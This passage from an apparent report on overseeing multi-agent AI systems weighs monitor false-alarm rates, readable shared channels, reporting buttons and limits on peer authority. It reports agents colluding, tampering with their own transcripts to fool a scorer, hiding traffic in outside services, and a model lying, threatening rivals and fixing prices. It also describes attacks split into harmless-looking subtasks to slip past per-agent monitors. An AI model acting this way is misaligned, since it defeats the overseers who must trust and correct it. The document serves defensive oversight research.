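Reading everything agents write to each other would help to answer the question about visibility, but a company with thousands of agents would have to give most of the reading to an automated monitor. Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. As an invented example, suppose agents have 100,000 exchanges in a month and 1 in 1,000 is collusive. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the collusive exchanges and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It then produces

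100 × 0.90 = 90 correct flags and 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 false ones.

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, about 4 per cent, are correct. Staff who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 350 hours and would still miss ten collusive exchanges. A company that automatically stopped every flagged exchange would interrupt 22 innocent ones for each collusive one.

Catching more of the collusion would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, which would stay under 5 per cent even if the monitor missed nothing. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise that share to about 31 per cent. Adding a second monitor of the same quality to check only the flagged exchanges would instead raise it to about 67 per cent, but only if the two monitors made independent mistakes. Anderson recommends using a different model for the monitor than for the agents it watches, ideally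 one from another family, and the same reasoning supports using two monitors that differ from each other.

A flag is much stronger evidence where collusion is common. If half the exchanges were collusive, about 98 per cent of the same monitor's flags would be right. Investigators who already have reason to suspect a group can therefore rely on a monitor that would be nearly useless for searching the whole company.

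Defenders may also trigger more false alarms than other agents, because they discuss attacks, block senders and sometimes keep their plans from outsiders. The detector that Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt often flagged honest private coordination. A monitor with a 2 per cent error rate on office email could have a much higher error rate on a security team's messages.

Monitors can miss real collusion too. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents can recognise willing partners through ordinary work talk that monitors often let pass.

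Sometimes no single agent's record looks suspicious. In a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to break cyberattacks into subtasks that looked harmless and gave them to other Claude agents. People directed the operation, so it was not collusion among agents, but it shows the limits of checking each agent separately. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that read one agent's record at a time failed against such attacks.

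### Shared channels that people can read

A company can give its agents an official channel and keep a complete record of it. Andy could follow Doug's warning to Mira because they used his server. In *Colosseum*, agents told to collude gained much less when a monitor read their private messages and posted its suspicions publicly. Removing communication would be a poor substitute, because agents unaware of each other break each other's work. Without communication, the agents in the undersea cable example also could not promise to wait.

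A record can be available and still be hard to read. The message board held about 1.2 million entries, and more than a million of them were encoded fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489. They found the written messages difficult to interpret without a lot of context, and their AI analysts produced over a thousand pages about them. A useful rule would require plain sentences and a stated purpose, though this would make messages longer and work slower. But Anderson warns that agents which learn to work together under tight limits on text and turns may develop messages that people find harder to interpret.

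The company must also keep the log on a system that the agents cannot reach, so that they cannot alter it. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people, but a false entry would also mislead a human reader.

Agents may not use an official channel even if they have one. Some of OpenAI's agents exchanged files through outside services as well as the board. Agents that only want technical help might prefer an official channel if it is easy to use, while agents with something to hide would have a reason to avoid it. OpenAI could test this by giving an official channel to half of its test agents and comparing the amount of hidden traffic in the two groups.

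An attacker who gets into a shared channel can read it, so during an active attack the agents may need a channel that only a few people can see. But then fewer people can notice if the agents have picked the wrong target.

### An easy way to reach a person

Theories of correction often assume that an agent can ask for help. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, including a case in which one defends against the other. Some of OpenAI's agents thought they could not ask a human for supervision.

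A reporting button would have removed that obstacle, but hardly any of the agents considered alerting a person. A single report might still have been enough if it had reached someone able and willing to halt the test.

Telling agents to report misconduct may not be enough either. Kaushik and colleagues instructed the ordinary agents in their experiments to flag suspicious behaviour, and none did. Those agents had little obvious wrongdoing to notice, and they could raise the alarm only in a channel that the suspects were reading. A private way to alert a person might work better. The possibility of being reported may also deter some misconduct. Claude Opus 4.8 worried about being reported in the vending-machine contest, although it went on to coordinate prices in that run.

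The main drawback is the time people spend checking reports. If 1,000 agents each send one mistaken report a month, and each report takes ten minutes to check, the total is about 167 hours, roughly one employee's working month. Attackers could add more false reports or use reports against an innocent agent, as the researchers did with their false accusation on Microsoft's platform. A report should therefore lead to an inquiry before any punishment.

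People may also answer too slowly. Anthropic notes that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, while agents on the message board gave each other as little as 40 seconds to object. One compromise is to let agents take a small, reversible step immediately, such as holding a message for an hour, but make them wait for approval before they do anything lasting. Some attacks would succeed during the wait, so the company has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

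### Limits on the authority agents grant each other

Agents on the message board often treated a peer's assignment or go-ahead as permission. A company could instead train its agents to treat messages from peers as information, and to look for permission only from a principal or an agent that a principal has put in charge.

Indirect evidence suggests that this would help. In *PROVE*, training an agent to insist on evidence from its partner nearly ended its collusion. The warning paragraph that stopped Papadopoulos's "mind viruses" told agents to refuse a certain kind of request from a peer. Neither experiment tested a large group whose members assigned each other work, so the effect on something like OpenAI's board is uncertain.

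The limit could depend on what the peer asks for. An agent could let a peer persuade it to pause or be more careful, but not to do something its principal had not allowed. Under this rule, Mira could still have followed Doug's advice to stop granting file requests, and the veto on the email would still have worked, but the peer's go-ahead would not have authorized running code on Hugging Face's systems.

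An attacker could exploit even this rule by sending false warnings until all work stopped, so pauses would have to expire unless a person renewed them. Caution can also do harm, since an agent that stops answering messages may ignore its owner or fail to respond to a real attack.

The rule would also have to allow legitimate delegation. A coordinating agent may need to give orders to dozens of subagents, and asking a person to approve each order would defeat the purpose of having a coordinator. The principal could give the coordinator a signed list of the tasks and systems it may assign. The coordinator could not extend the list or pass on more authority than it has. A narrow list would protect outsiders better but would send more requests back to people.

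Training agents to resist their peers is also risky. According to Anderson, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in the vending-machine contest, and Anthropic partly blamed training meant to help the model withstand adversarial agents. Anderson also worries that such training could make agents more attached to their current goals and less willing to accept correction. Developers who train an agent to refuse a peer's orders should therefore test whether it still obeys its principal, including when the principal tells it to abandon a task it has nearly finished.
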